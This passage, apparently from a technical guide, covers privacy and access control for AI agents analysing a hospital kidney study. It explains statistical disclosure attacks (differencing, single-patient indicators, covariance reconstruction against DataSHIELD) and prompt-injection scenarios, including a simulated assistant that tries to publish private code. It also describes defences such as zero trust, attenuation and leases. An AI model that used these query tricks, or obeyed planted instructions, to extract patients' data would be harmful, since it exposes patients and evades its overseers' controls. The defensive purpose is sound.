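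His preferred solution was the capability, a reference that both identifies a file and authorises its holder to use it. The compiler would have held one capability for its statistics file and received another from the user for the debugging output. A user without a capability for the billing file could not have passed one to the compiler. In the kidney study, the program that starts the analysis agent could give it a capability for the seven-column table. The agent would pass this to the statistics tool, which would have no other access to patient data. A request for postcodes would fail because neither the agent nor the tool held a capability for that column.

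Hardy warns that some systems that added capabilities to older mechanisms ended up with the disadvantages of both. A hospital with ordinary software can get much of the benefit of capabilities more simply by running the tool under a separate account that can read only the seven-column table. The account's authority is still ambient, but it covers only what the study needs.

Pipelines with several agents make the problem harder because a restriction can be lost as it passes from one system to the next. In Wei and Xiong's example, a policy to send one summary to Alice becomes a credential that permits sending mail, and then a check that the credential is valid. In the hospital, "run the planned regression on seven fields" could similarly become "may use the statistics tool" and finally "has a valid login". Each check would pass without enforcing the original restriction.

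### Case 3: the files are closed, but permitted methods reveal a patient

Suppose the tool enforces the list and the agent has no other route to the records, so the agent receives only summaries and can't display a row. Two permitted summaries can still reveal one patient's result.

The agent asks for the mean HbA1c of 41 patients and receives 58.0 mmol/mol. It then excludes one patient and receives 57.5 for the remaining 40. The total for all 41 is 41 × 58.0 = 2,378 and the total without the patient is 40 × 57.5 = 2,300, so the patient's own value is 78, which indicates poorly controlled diabetes. If the tool had rounded both means to one decimal place, the true value could be anywhere from about 74 to 82, which would still reveal the poor control.

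Statisticians call this differencing, and it can happen by accident. A paper might report one mean for all 41 patients and another after excluding a patient with a missing follow-up measurement. Anyone who knew which patient had dropped out could calculate that patient's value from the two means.

A single regression can give the same answer. The agent creates an indicator variable that is 1 for the chosen patient and 0 for the other 40, and uses it to predict HbA1c. The intercept is the mean of the other 40 patients, 57.5, and the indicator's coefficient is the chosen patient's difference from that mean, 20.5. Their sum is the chosen patient's HbA1c, 78. The econometrician David Giles states that an indicator for one observation leaves the other coefficients as they would be if the analyst had dropped that observation. The indicator's coefficient then makes the regression fit the chosen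 patient exactly. If the regression also includes age and sex, the agent would need to know the patient's age and sex to recover the value.

Statisticians studied these problems long before AI agents, because national statistical offices wanted to let outsiders analyse confidential data without seeing it. *Data Dissemination and Disclosure Limitation in a World Without Microdata* (Gomatam, Karr and colleagues, 2004) described servers that accept requests for regressions and return only the results. It showed how someone who knows one unusual fact about a person could build an indicator from it, or transform a variable so that the person dominates the fit. Combining ordinary categories can have the same effect. If the kidney study has only one man over 90 in the treatment group, a regression with a separate term for every combination of age band, sex and treatment gives his result exactly.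 A regression server also has to withhold the predicted values and residuals (the gaps between predictions and true values) that statistical software normally reports for each patient, because adding the two gives the patient's true value.

Gomatam and colleagues called attacks through transformed variables mainly hypothetical, since the few existing servers did not allow transformations. Bleninger, Drechsler and Ronning (2011), in *Remote data access and the risk of disclosure from linear regression*, later tested the risk on a German survey of businesses. They found that simple linear regression and commonly available background knowledge were enough to reveal sensitive values. They also note that an agency can easily block such an attack once it knows about it, but that there may be many less obvious ones. *Disclosure Risk from Factor Scores* (2014) describes the same difficulty with the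 lists of allowed queries that remote systems usually have. It isn't always easy to identify the queries that should be left off.

Ritchie (2019) disagrees about how serious the danger is. In *Analyzing the disclosure risk of regression coefficients*, he concludes that linear regression coefficients pose no substantive risk in realistic environments and that research facilities should treat them as safe to release. A counting argument supports this conclusion for ordinary regressions. If the kidney analysis estimates ten coefficients from 4,000 patients, an enormous number of possible data sets would produce the same ten coefficients.

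Much of the disagreement comes from the setting. Ritchie is concerned with facilities where researchers work directly with the records and staff check results before publication. A researcher there has no need to build a strange regression to learn a patient's HbA1c, because the value is already on the screen. An analysis agent that queries a closed server is not supposed to see the rows, but it can choose its own groups and send thousands of requests. The planned regression may be safe to publish even though it is unsafe to let the agent run any regression it chooses.

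An analyst can reconstruct patient data even when the server's answers are slightly inaccurate. Suppose a column records whether each of n patients has ever had depression, as 1 or 0. The analyst repeatedly asks how many patients in a randomly chosen group have a 1, and the server adds a small error to each count. In 2003, Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim proved that if the errors are small compared with √n, and the analyst asks on the order of n log n questions, the analyst can reconstruct almost the whole column. A computer searches for a column of ones and zeros that fits all the answers, allowing for the added error. A column that was wrong for many patients would give a count too far from the server's answer for some of the groups, so any column that fits must be right for nearly everyone.

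For 4,000 patients, √n is about 63 and n log n is about 33,000. These numbers give only a sense of scale, because the theorem describes how the quantities grow and doesn't set exact thresholds. It also applies only to a server that answers questions about arbitrary groups, not to one that provides a fixed set of planned tables. But a program can easily make 33,000 requests, and rounding off a few unnecessary decimal places or adding a little random error would not make a server that answers arbitrary questions safe.

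### DataSHIELD

The strongest case for an allowlist is DataSHIELD, open-source software for analysing health data that several institutions hold separately. It began in 2009 and now has more than 20 community-developed packages. It sends approved analysis commands to the data and returns only summaries (Avraam, Wilson and colleagues, 2025, *DataSHIELD*). For many common models, combining these summaries gives mathematically the same result as analysing all the records in one place.

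A request passes through several checks:

1. Software at the hospital verifies the user's identity, the data set and the functions that the user may call.
2. A filter called the R parser, after the statistical language R, rejects any other function and any argument with forbidden characters.
3. The approved function checks its inputs and applies disclosure rules, such as a limit on the number of terms in a regression relative to the number of patients.
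4. The function either saves its result on the server and returns a status message, or returns a summary after a further check.

DataSHIELD has no equivalent of R's print command, and its regressions don't return predicted values or residuals. By default, it won't return a table if any non-empty cell has fewer than three patients, or create a subset of fewer than three. Only the institution that holds the data can change these minimums. The institution can also limit each user to the variables in an approved application, so DataSHIELD combines its list of methods with field permissions. Researchers can develop their code on synthetic data with similar statistical patterns. An AI agent could use the same data to find its programming errors without displaying a patient's row.

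Huth, Arruda and colleagues (2023), in *Accessibility of covariance information creates vulnerability in Federated Learning frameworks*, tested these safeguards by acting as an authorised but malicious analyst using DataSHIELD version 6.2.0. They placed their own chosen columns of numbers on the server, then requested covariances, which measure how two columns vary together, and means. Each covariance between a chosen column and the hidden column gave them an equation about the hidden values, and with as many equations as patients they could solve for every value. They recovered 250 body mass index values from a synthetic data set, with a maximum error of 2 × 10⁻¹², about the limit of the computer's precision.

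DataSHIELD permitted each request. It required more than six observations for a covariance and, for a yes-or-no variable, at least three patients in each category. The second rule would have blocked an indicator for a single patient, but it did not apply because the chosen columns contained continuous numbers. Random error in the answers did not prevent the attack either, because repeating it many times and averaging the results made the errors cancel out. The same approach worked on TensorFlow Federated, another system for analysing distributed data, although its developers intended the version attacked for experiments.

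DataSHIELD's maintainers had responded to an early version of the paper in *Statement* (Avraam, Burton and colleagues, 2022). They explained that the system's eight main thresholds were meant to stop disclosure in a single step. They argued that the new method didn't materially change the protection of studies with strong data agreements, which forbid users from trying to identify anyone. Users who break this rule can lose access to data or be dismissed. An attack in several steps also leaves a sequence of commands in the server's log, and the maintainers believed they could detect every such attack reported to them so far by expanding and analysing the logs. They said the only safe response to a single-step disclosure is to remove or repair the function, as they had already done with one that displayed every value of a continuous variable.

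Huth and colleagues reply that security shouldn't rest entirely on the analyst's honesty. If it did, institutions could pool their records and trust the analyst with them. However, *Federated Time‐to‐Event Data Analysis Using Piecewise Exponential Regression in DataSHIELD* reports no known case of anyone using a multi-step attack maliciously against the system. This is some evidence that agreements and logs deter researchers, though attacks may have gone unnoticed.

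The threat of sanctions is a weaker deterrent when an AI agent runs the analysis. A hospital can sanction the researcher responsible, but the agent may send several thousand commands, and the researcher may not know what they were. A hospital that used DataSHIELD with agents would need a separate login for each agent, and preferably automatic monitoring that stops a suspicious sequence of commands before it finishes. DataSHIELD's developers were working on such monitoring in 2025.

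They had also changed the default mode, which, according to Avraam and colleagues, now blocks functions associated with known inference attacks, including those that place chosen numbers on the server. It still lets analysts select subsets. Groups of 41 and 40 are far above the minimum of three, so the default thresholds would not prevent the HbA1c subtraction. A stricter mode also blocks the subsetting functions, but then analysts cannot select women, or patients over 70, for themselves. The kidney study could accept this because its plan lists the subgroups in advance, and the hospital could prepare them before the agent starts.

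### Minimum group sizes, query limits and added noise

Many institutions refuse to release a count below five or ten, and a common first response to these attacks is to raise that minimum. A minimum protects a patient who is alone in a table cell, but it doesn't stop someone from subtracting one large group from another. Gomatam and colleagues add that published totals can sometimes be used to work out a count that the table leaves out. Minimums mainly hinder research into rare conditions. If only four patients in the kidney study had a serious side effect, a minimum of five would hide an important finding. Avraam and colleagues accept that a study of a rare disease may need a minimum of one, which has no effect.

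For regressions, Gomatam and colleagues proposed more specific rules. A server could require at least three people with different outcomes for every indicator variable, reject regressions that predict identifying fields such as age or sex, and prevent users from splitting a continuous variable into categories. The researchers expected the loss to research to be small in many cases. However, the rules cover only attacks that somebody has already thought of.

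A server could limit queries by recording every answer and refusing any request that would reveal a patient when combined with earlier answers. But each answer makes some later questions unanswerable. An agent that wasted its early requests on faulty code could prevent its own main analysis, and one research group's requests could block requests that another group needs. In 2004 Gomatam and colleagues considered it an open question whether such a server was possible. They describe an alternative, which is to choose the full set of answers in advance and assess the risk of releasing them together. An analysis plan makes this practical. If the kidney study needs five tables and two regressions, the hospital can check those seven results for revealing differences before the agent receives any of them.

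The server has to count requests for the study as a whole. If it counts them separately for each agent, one sub-agent can ask for the mean of 41 patients and another for the mean of 40, without either doing anything unusual. Wei and Xiong give the example of two agents that are each allowed one purchase and together buy two items. Surapani and colleagues call such combined limits one of the main unsolved problems in authorising agents.

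Differential privacy offers a mathematical guarantee that covers combinations as well as single answers. The server adds random noise to its results, and a number called ε (epsilon) measures how much one patient's record can affect them. Let D and D′ be two data sets that differ in one patient's record, and let M be the noisy analysis. M satisfies ε-differential privacy if, for every set S of possible results,

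P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) ∈ S).

With a small ε, any result is almost as likely with one version of the patient's record as with another, so it reveals little about that patient. At ε = 1, the probabilities differ by at most a factor of about 2.7. The values of ε for successive analyses add up, and an institution can cap the total, called the privacy budget, after which the server stops answering. This prevents an analyst from repeating a question until the noise averages out.

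In the HbA1c example, suppose the server treats any value below 20 as 20 and any value above 150 as 150. Changing one patient's record can then move the mean of 41 patients by at most 130 ÷ 41, or about 3.2. The usual method with ε = 1 adds noise with a standard deviation of about 4.5 to each mean. The subtraction multiplies the noise in both means by about 40, so the patient's supposed value of 78 has a standard deviation of about 260, which makes it useless. The noise also makes the group's mean less precise, and a published mean of 58.0 could easily have been 54 or 62. For all 4,000 patients, the same calculation gives a standard deviation of only about 0.05, which hardly affects the result.

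Small groups are common in clinical research. *Federated Analysis With Differential Privacy in Oncology Research* (Ryffel, Créquit and colleagues, 2025) used DataSHIELD to compare lung cancer treatment before and after the first wave of COVID-19, with about 50 patients from each of three French hospitals. Values of ε close to 1 produced unusable results, so the researchers chose 5 for simple summaries and 60 for significance tests on continuous variables. At ε = 60, the factor e^ε is about 10²⁶, which provides practically no privacy guarantee.

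Most of the noisy counts were within one or two patients of the true ones, but the averages changed more. The mean length of first treatment rose by 75.5 days between the two periods in the exact data and by 97.9 days in the noisy data. The noise also lowered the p-value from 0.09 to 0.051, just above the usual 5 per cent threshold. Ryffel and colleagues didn't attempt noisy versions of the study's two main models, a linear regression and a survival analysis, because they judged these too complex to implement with a moderate privacy budget. They estimate that the more demanding operations would suit about a thousand patients per hospital. Differential privacy would be more realistic for the kidney study, which has 4,000 patients, at least for its main comparison.

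Huth and colleagues found the same conflict from the attacker's side. With a total privacy budget (ε) of at most about 1.1, they could not recover the hidden values, but an honest analyst could not work either, because computing a single covariance used up the whole budget.

### What each control protects

The methods in these attacks could use only the columns that the server made available. Means and covariances can't return an address from a table that contains no addresses, however an agent combines them. Field limits therefore protect the 193 fields that the kidney study doesn't need, even against attacks that nobody predicted. The remaining fields may still allow a good guess at a missing one. For example, an insulin prescription strongly suggests diabetes even if the table has no column for diagnoses.

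Field limits do not protect the HbA1c value of 78, because the study needs HbA1c. Method and output rules are meant to protect such data. They can prevent the agent from seeing individual values, or keep values it has seen out of the published paper.

| Arrangement | A patient's address | One patient's HbA1c |
|---|---|---|
| Method list in the prompt, 200 fields readable | The agent can read it | The agent can read it |
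| Method list enforced by a tool, 200-field file still readable | The agent can read it | The agent can read it |
| Method list enforced, files closed, tool covers 200 fields | Permitted queries may reveal it | Permitted queries may reveal it |
| Seven fields readable, no method list | Not in the table | The agent can read it |
| Method list enforced, files closed, tool covers seven fields | Not in the table | Permitted queries may reveal it |

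Under the last arrangement, the analysis agent may not need to read patient-level records at all. A linear regression needs only certain totals from the data, and DataSHIELD can supply these while the seven columns stay on the server. The agent's read access could then fall from seven fields to none. It could no longer inspect odd records, such as a kidney measurement of 999 that a laboratory entered to mean "missing", so an ordinary program or a person with access would have to find such errors first. Somebody would also have to check the results before release, as staff do for OpenSAFELY, an English platform for analysing health records. If the study needs a method that DataSHIELD doesn't offer and the agent must read rows, the hospital can give the agent the seven-column table and apply the output rules to whatever leaves the environment.

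## Zero trust applied to each pipeline step

A list of permitted fields protects patients only if software enforces it separately for each sub-agent. Under zero trust, the system does this by checking each request individually, wherever it comes from. *Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert et al., 2020) is the standard account. NIST published it for US federal agencies, but other organisations may also use it.

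Organisations used to concentrate their defences at the edge of the network, so an attacker who got past the firewall could move between systems with little resistance. The Jericho Forum, a group of security specialists, publicised this weakness in 2004, and John Kindervag of the research firm Forrester later coined the term "zero trust". Rose and colleagues illustrate the problem with an airport, where staff screen passengers once and then trust everyone in the boarding area. They call such an area an implicit trust zone and say it should be as small as possible. A shared service account creates a large implicit trust zone because it gives every sub-agent the same access.

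Seven tenets summarise the approach. An organisation should:

1. treat every data source and computing service as a resource to protect
2. secure all communication, including traffic inside its own network
3. grant access to one resource for one session, with the least privilege the task needs
4. base access on a policy that can take account of current conditions, such as the time and the requester's recent behaviour
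5. monitor the security of its equipment and software
6. authenticate and authorise before allowing access, and keep checking during the session
7. collect information about its systems and traffic, and use it to improve security

Rose and colleagues describe these as ideals that few organisations will reach in full. For the kidney study, the most useful is the limit of one resource and one session, so an agent does not inherit access to the extract from its permission to read the finished tables. Treating everything as a resource also protects places that a research team may overlook, such as the folder of half-finished tables and the log of the agents' queries.

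### Who decides and who blocks

Zero trust splits each check between a policy decision point, which decides whether to allow a request, and a policy enforcement point, which lets the request through or blocks it. The decision point has two parts. A policy engine makes and logs the decision, and a policy administrator carries it out by issuing a credential for the session and signalling the enforcement point to open or close the connection.

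In the kidney study, the orchestrator requests the start of the analysis step. The policy engine checks that a person has approved the current plan and that the group-building step has finished. The policy administrator then issues the analysis agent a credential that works for 30 minutes on one table. The database is the enforcement point, and it returns the seven columns but rejects a query for postcodes. The language model writes the queries but does not decide which ones succeed.

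An enforcement point can only control traffic that passes through it. A gateway at the entrance to a secure research environment can check that a researcher belongs to the project, but it can't identify which of five agents inside is opening a file. Rose and colleagues describe a similar compromise for old databases that can't work with their own gateway, in which one gateway protects a group of resources and users may be able to see some they have no permission to use. A hospital with such a database could copy the seven columns to a newer database and control access there.

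### Permissions for the kidney study

In the table, each step has its own identity and permissions. The credential lifetimes are examples that a hospital would adjust to match how long each step usually takes.

| Step | Identity | May read | May write | Network access | Credential lasts | Log entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | kidney-plan | Field names, descriptions, counts of missing values | Draft plan | Model, literature search | 2 hours | Draft version, searches |
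| Building the group | kidney-group | Study code, date of birth, sex, diagnoses, prescriptions, dated laboratory results | Study table, exclusion counts | Model, database | 1 hour | Columns and number of rows read |
| Analysis | kidney-analysis | Seven-column view | Code, result tables | Model, database | 30 minutes | Queries, code run, plan version |
| Checking | kidney-check | Seven-column view, code, result tables | Checked tables, list of faults | Model, database | 30 minutes | Tables passed or refused, with reasons |
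| Writing | kidney-write | Plan, checked tables | Draft paper | Model, literature search | 2 hours | Files opened, searches |

The planning and writing agents read no patient rows, so they can safely use a literature search. The field descriptions they are given need checking first, because data dictionaries often include example values copied from real patients. An ordinary program replaces each medical record number with a study code before the group-building step starts. The extract has one row per patient, so the agent doesn't need the original number to match records.

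In *Overlaying Governance*, Ibrahim and Li (2026) argue that an agent should have its own identity instead of impersonating a user, and should act only when a user has delegated authority to it. The log can then name both the agent and the researcher it was working for. The log records which columns the agent read and how many rows, but not the values, so it doesn't become another copy of the patient data.

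None of the five agents can change the permissions or the data dictionary. Lee and Lee (2026), in *Subjects, Not Authors*, show why the dictionary matters. They studied agents that draft data-sharing rules for companies exchanging trade documents, and tested 90 small edits to one agreement. Six edits changed only how the system classified a field, not the text of the rules. All six changed what the system authorised, but a tool that compared policy versions passed them. Suppose one of the hospital's rules allows access to every field labelled "non-identifying". An agent that could give postcode that label would gain access to it without editing any permissions.

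### Enforcement below the model

The simplest control is a database view, a stored query that users can read as if it were a table. The study table may contain working columns, such as the dates of the chosen laboratory results, and the view leaves them out:

```sql
CREATE VIEW kidney_main AS
SELECT study_code, age_band, sex, treatment,
       kidney_start, kidney_month12, hba1c_start
FROM study_table
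WHERE eligible = true;

GRANT SELECT ON kidney_main TO kidney_analysis;
```

The last line gives the analysis agent's account permission to read the view. The account has no permission on the study table or the extract, so a query to either returns an error, regardless of the agent's instructions or any planted command.

Many databases can also restrict access by column and row. A column permission could let the group-building agent read diagnoses but not addresses, and a row permission could limit it to patients with diabetes. However, in the PostgreSQL database system, a table's owner normally bypasses its row restrictions, so an agent's account should not own the table it reads.

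Database permissions do not protect a copy of the extract saved in a folder, so the analysis runs in a container, an isolated space where programs can access only the files and connections that an administrator provides. The container holds the statistical software and an empty folder for results, so a script that searches for the raw extract cannot find it. Rose and colleagues note that an enforcement point can accept requests from an isolated application and refuse them from other programs on the same machine. The organisation then has to maintain and secure every container.

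*The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (Sharma and Shah, 2026) proposes an architecture for running agents with several layers of such controls. A gateway restricts tool calls, a sandbox limits files and network connections, and the operating system's kernel can block low-level operations. Each layer covers different routes of access. For example, a Python script that opens the extract directly would bypass the gateway, but the sandbox would stop it.

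Each container receives only its own step's credential, and only when the step starts. The credential is short-lived, so it soon stops working if it ends up in a log or an attacker copies it. Until it expires, the attacker can read everything the agent could. Rose and colleagues add that software agents may log in with a simple key where a person would need a second proof of identity, which makes a stolen key easier to use.

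Blocking outbound traffic removes most ways of sending data out of the container, but the agent must still connect to its model, and any row the agent displays goes to whoever runs that model. For steps that read patient data, the hospital can run the model on its own computers or use a provider whose contract covers that data.

Other permitted connections also need attention. Lee and Lee write that in July 2026, OpenAI's agents had no direct internet access during an evaluation but communicated with one another through a permitted software mirror. The hospital can install the statistical packages before the analysis starts so that no mirror is needed.

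### The attenuation rule

Sub-agents can start further sub-agents. The analysis agent might hand its figures to a plotting agent, for example. Attenuation means that permissions can narrow at each such step but never widen:

Perm(child) ⊆ Perm(parent).

Perm(x) is the set of permissions that agent x holds, and ⊆ means that everything in the first set is also in the second. An analysis agent with access to seven fields can pass on access only to those fields. *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (2026) extends the rule to a chain of any length. If each agent's permissions lie within those of the agent before it, the last agent has no permission that the first lacks.

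Wei and Xiong's access-control model, the source of the email examples earlier, applies the rule to more than data. Wei and Xiong describe a grant γ by its capabilities C (what the agent may do), obligations O (what must happen first), context constraints X (which sources may settle a choice) and validity conditions Δ (such as an expiry time). A child's grant γ′ is an attenuation of γ, written γ′ ≤ γ, if

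C′ ⊆ C, O ⊆ O′, X ⊆ X′ and Δ′ ⇒ Δ.

The child can have only capabilities that its parent has. It inherits all of the parent's obligations and constraints, and may add more. Its validity conditions must be at least as strict as the parent's. For instance, if the parent needs a person's approval before releasing a table, the child needs it too.

Under their theorem, "Delegation cannot amplify", no agent in the chain can cause an effect outside the capabilities of the root grant γ₀, provided that an enforcement point verifies the credential at every delegation. The proof is by induction. The root satisfies γ₀ ≤ γ₀. If an agent's grant lies within the root's, and its child's grant lies within the agent's, then the child's grant also lies within the root's. Enforcement points check every action against the agent's grant, so no action can exceed the root's capabilities. For this to work, the credential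 has to list the capabilities themselves, because each database would need its own definition of a label such as "study access".

Several designs implement the rule in software. In *AgentKernel* (2026), the issuer compares a proposed child agent's permissions with the parent's signed credential before issuing a new credential. *AGENTCAP* (2026) requires a signature for each delegation and an explicit rule about which types of agent may delegate to which. It verifies delegations from the last agent back to the first, checking at every step whether anyone has withdrawn the grant, so withdrawing one agent's grant disables every agent below it.

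### Why attenuation is not enough

Full inheritance satisfies the attenuation rule, because every set is a subset of itself. An orchestrator with access to 200 fields can pass all 200 to the analysis agent, and the proof's starting point, γ₀ ≤ γ₀, allows this. The theorem guarantees that the agent cannot reach any field beyond those 200, but the agent can still read the 193 that the study doesn't need.

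*DelegateGuard* (2026) has a stricter version, in which a child's purpose, data labels, operations and destinations must stay within the parent's. The child's delegation depth, the number of further delegations the grant allows, must also fall at each step. An exact copy of the parent's grant therefore fails, but a grant of the same 200 fields with a depth of one instead of two would pass.

The missing element is the task. *When Child Inherits* (2026), a formal model of how agents start sub-agents, requires each sub-agent's access to stay within what its assigned role allows. With R(child) for the fields that the child's step needs according to the analysis plan, the rule for the kidney study becomes

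Perm(child) ⊆ Perm(parent) ∩ R(child),

where ∩ means the fields that appear in both sets. If the parent has 200 fields and the analysis needs seven of them, the child can receive at most seven, and full inheritance fails the test. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, likewise recommend narrowing authority at each delegation and authorising every privileged action again.

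### The orchestrator or an independent issuer

If the orchestrator hands out permissions under this rule, it must hold every permission that any step needs. It can therefore access diagnoses, prescriptions and laboratory results, although its only job is to start the steps in order. It also reads the final message from each sub-agent, so a command planted in a patient's record could reach the agent with the most access through one of those messages.

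The alternative is an independent issuer, an ordinary program that acts as the policy administrator. The orchestrator sends the issuer a request to start the analysis step under version 3 of the plan. The issuer looks up the seven approved fields and sends a credential straight to the analysis container, so the orchestrator never holds it. A hijacked orchestrator could still start steps in the wrong order, repeat them or give misleading instructions, but it could not read a patient's row itself or give the writing agent permission to do so.

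This arrangement changes the meaning of "parent" in the formula, which must now be the approved grant for the whole study, from which the issuer takes each step's share. If the orchestrator were the parent, the analysis agent could not receive any patient fields, because the orchestrator has none. Sharma and Shah similarly let agents narrow the authority they pass on, but require any wider authority to come from an independent source.

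An independent issuer also concentrates the risk in one component. Rose and colleagues warn that an administrator's mistake in the policy engine can disrupt the whole organisation, and that an attacker who takes over the policy administrator could open any resource. They recommend logging every configuration change. The issuer's advantage over an orchestrating agent is that it can run fixed code without ever reading patients' text, so a command planted in a clinic note has no effect on it.

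A hospital can build a basic issuer with existing database accounts, but common standards for agents are less settled. OAuth, the usual standard for letting one program act for a user, issues tokens with a fixed scope. Ibrahim and Li point out that these tokens cannot adapt once issued, and that agents delegating to other agents would need several nested ones. They propose conditions that the system checks at the time of use, such as "valid only on secure hardware". Booth and colleagues list OAuth among the standards NIST may build on, along with SPIFFE, which gives running programs a verifiable identity. Their draft drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), which announces a conference session on NIST's next steps in November 2026.

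### What credentials do not cover

An agent can receive patient data that its credentials don't allow it to fetch if another agent includes that data in a message. Suppose the group-building agent finishes by sending the analysis agent the message "12 patients excluded, including one with HIV who moved to Leeds in March". The analysis agent now has a diagnosis and a location in its context, although it isn't permitted to read either. The database log shows nothing unusual because the analysis agent never queried those columns.

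In *When Child Inherits*, a sub-agent can receive all, part or none of its parent's memory. A fork, or copy of its parent, receives all of it, regardless of what the fork's own credential allows. Receiving part of the memory is safer only if something reliable selects that part. Sharma and Shah want the surrounding software to assemble a limited input for each step, without unnecessary details, instead of passing on the whole history. Lee and Lee list this kind of relay among the threats their design does not address.

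In the kidney study, an ordinary program could accept only a fixed form from the group-building agent. The form would contain the number of patients excluded from each treatment group and a reason chosen from a list. The analysis agent would take its instructions from the approved plan instead of from another agent's free text. The group-building agent could no longer explain an unexpected problem to the analysis agent in its own words, but it could send that explanation to a member of staff with permission to read the records.

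Filtering free text is less reliable than using a fixed form. Lee and Lee tested a program that removes protected fields from the data a tool returns. The protected fields reached the model in all 105 cases when the only safeguard was an instruction in the prompt, and in none when the program was in place. But the program removes only named fields, so it would miss a diagnosis written in a comment, for example. When sensitive values appeared outside the named fields, the model received them in all seven cases tested.

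Intermediate files can carry patient data in less obvious ways. For example, the model produced by R's standard linear regression function includes, by default, the data used to fit it. If the analysis agent saves this model and the writing agent opens the file to format a table, the writing agent also receives the patients' values for every variable in the regression. The handover program should therefore accept only plain result tables.

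Temporary files and caches can also expose data to steps that shouldn't see it. The group-building agent might write dates of birth to a shared temporary folder, or a database tool might store a query's result and return it to the next agent that requests it. Each step needs its own temporary storage, which the system deletes when the step ends, and a cache must check the requester's permissions before it returns anything. Deletion protects later steps but can't undo an earlier disclosure. Wei and Xiong note that revoking read access likewise doesn't recall data an agent has already released.

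Combining permitted data can also produce a result more sensitive than any of its parts. Booth and colleagues ask, as an open question for NIST's project, how a system should judge the sensitivity of data that an agent has combined and whether the user may see the result. A fixed handover form avoids part of the problem because staff can assess the combination before the study starts.

### Zero-trust models for agents

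A credential can stay valid after the agent using it, or another agent it depends on, has become unreliable. *Agent-ZTA* (Khan and Syed, 2026) therefore distinguishes the permissions delegated to an agent, D, from those it may use at time t, E(t). E(t) can shrink and recover but must stay within D.

In one example, a user delegates to agent A, which delegates to B, which delegates to C. Agent C may read and write a resource. If a monitor reports that A may be compromised, the policy can suspend C's write permission but keep its read permission, without changing C's credential. A report about C also leads the system to reassess the parts of B's work that depend on C, while unrelated branches continue. If the status information is missing or out of date, the system refuses the request.

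Suppose a monitor reports that the agent extracting smoking status has followed an instruction planted in a clinic note, making the column it wrote suspect. Under Agent-ZTA, the hospital could hold back the analysis that uses this column while the writing agent continues with the methods section. Agent-ZTA leaves detection to other software, so its usefulness depends on how often the monitor catches problems and how quickly it reports them. Khan and Syed support Agent-ZTA with logical properties and worked examples but give no measurements.

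*An Action-Centric Zero Trust Maturity Model for Agentic AI Environments* (Mok, Jo and Lee, 2026) presents AI-ZTMM, a broader tool that organisations can use to assess their own controls. It builds on a model by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which covers identity, devices, networks, applications and data. AI-ZTMM adds 41 security functions for agents, each with four levels of maturity.

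AI-ZTMM extends least privilege to "least agency", which also limits how freely an agent can act with the permissions it has. For the analysis agent, this could mean a cap of 200 queries. The cap would not affect the planned regression, but it would block attacks that need thousands of slightly different requests.

Mok and colleagues compared both models with 38 case studies from MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. CISA's model had no directly relevant control for 59.7 per cent of the attack stages, and the two models together covered 84.4 per cent. These figures measure the share of stages with a relevant control, not how many attacks the controls would stop.

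### Elastic least privilege

Fixed permissions suit a study with a fixed plan. For work that changes as it proceeds, *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) proposes permissions that expand temporarily and then return to a minimum. An agent always holds a small baseline of permissions. It can gain more within an envelope set by its owner, but it can never exceed a ceiling set by the organisation. In an exploratory version of the kidney study, the baseline could be the seven planned fields and the envelope the 30 fields the study may plausibly need. The ceiling could forbid an agent from combining patient data with open internet access.

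Each loan is a lease that expires automatically. In their example, permission to read lasts at most 60 minutes and permission to write at most 20. Borrowing also uses up a budget that refills slowly, an idea that goes back to a 2004 proposal for rationing access to US intelligence documents. The cost per minute is

ρ = s × Σ h w,

where the sum runs over everything the agent has borrowed. The weight w reflects the power of the permission (1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administration), and h rises when the agent makes repeated requests. The multiplier s rises as the agent approaches a forbidden combination. When the budget reaches zero, the issuer withdraws every lease.

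The main forbidden combination is exposure to untrusted text, access to sensitive data, and a way to send data out or change outside systems. If an agent has a fraction φ of these three properties, s = 1/(1 − φ), which is 1.5 for one property and 3 for two. The issuer does not grant the third property, however much budget remains.

These properties persist after a lease expires, because the agent's context still contains what it read. An agent that has read clinic notes has handled text that is both sensitive and untrusted, so it cannot get internet access until the system discards its context and starts a new session. Sub-agents share their parent's properties, so if the whole kidney study ran as one session, the writing agent would lose its literature search as soon as another agent read patient records. The hospital would have to run the writing step as a separate session and pass it only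 checked tables.

Parkinson and colleagues illustrate the scheme with a coding assistant. Repairing a faulty program uses 93 units of budget if the assistant borrows write permission only when needed, compared with 240 if it borrows every permission for 20 minutes at the start. In a second task, the assistant encounters a planted instruction to collect its user's private code and publish it. It gains access to eight private code collections, for 11 to 18 minutes each, before its budget runs out. The ceiling blocks both attempts to publish, including one made after the leases have ended. These figures come from a short simulation with parameters chosen for illustration, so they show how the rules work but are not evidence of how a real system would perform.

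Time limits would protect patient data less than the example may suggest, because a database can return all 28,000 values in the seven-column table in well under a second. A one-minute lease exposes nearly as much as a one-hour lease. The budget can limit how many extra fields an agent borrows, but the persistent restriction does more to keep the data inside the hospital. That restriction works only if every route to the data passes through the issuer and staff have labelled the data correctly. If nobody has marked clinic notes as untrusted text, the system won't detect the dangerous combination.

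Automatic borrowing also conflicts with a fixed analysis plan. An agent could borrow an eighth field, find a striking result and return the field before anyone noticed. The hospital could prevent this by requiring a person to approve an amendment to the plan before each lease starts.

### Set-up, delay and upkeep

Separate permissions create administrative work. A research group with 20 studies a year and five steps in each would need 100 agent identities, each with its own permissions and container. A program can generate most of these from the approved plans and remove them when a study ends, but somebody has to write and maintain that program.

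The checks add little delay. Wei and Xiong cite a technical report in which verifying a delegation took about 0.22 milliseconds per step, so checking 1,000 queries through a chain of two delegations would take less than half a second. Human approval takes much longer. Lee and Lee estimate that a central office would need one approver for every 20 to 138 organisations sharing data, depending on how often the organisations change their rules. Approvers may also stop reading requests carefully. Parkinson and colleagues cite a company whose users approved 93 per cent of the permission requests from its coding agent.

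Permissions need updating when the hospital's systems change. Suppose a new laboratory system stores kidney results in a different field, and nobody adds that field to the group-building agent's permissions. Patients tested after the change will appear to have no 12-month measurement, and the agent will exclude them. The study will run without an error but leave out its most recent patients. A sudden rise in the exclusion counts would be the main warning.

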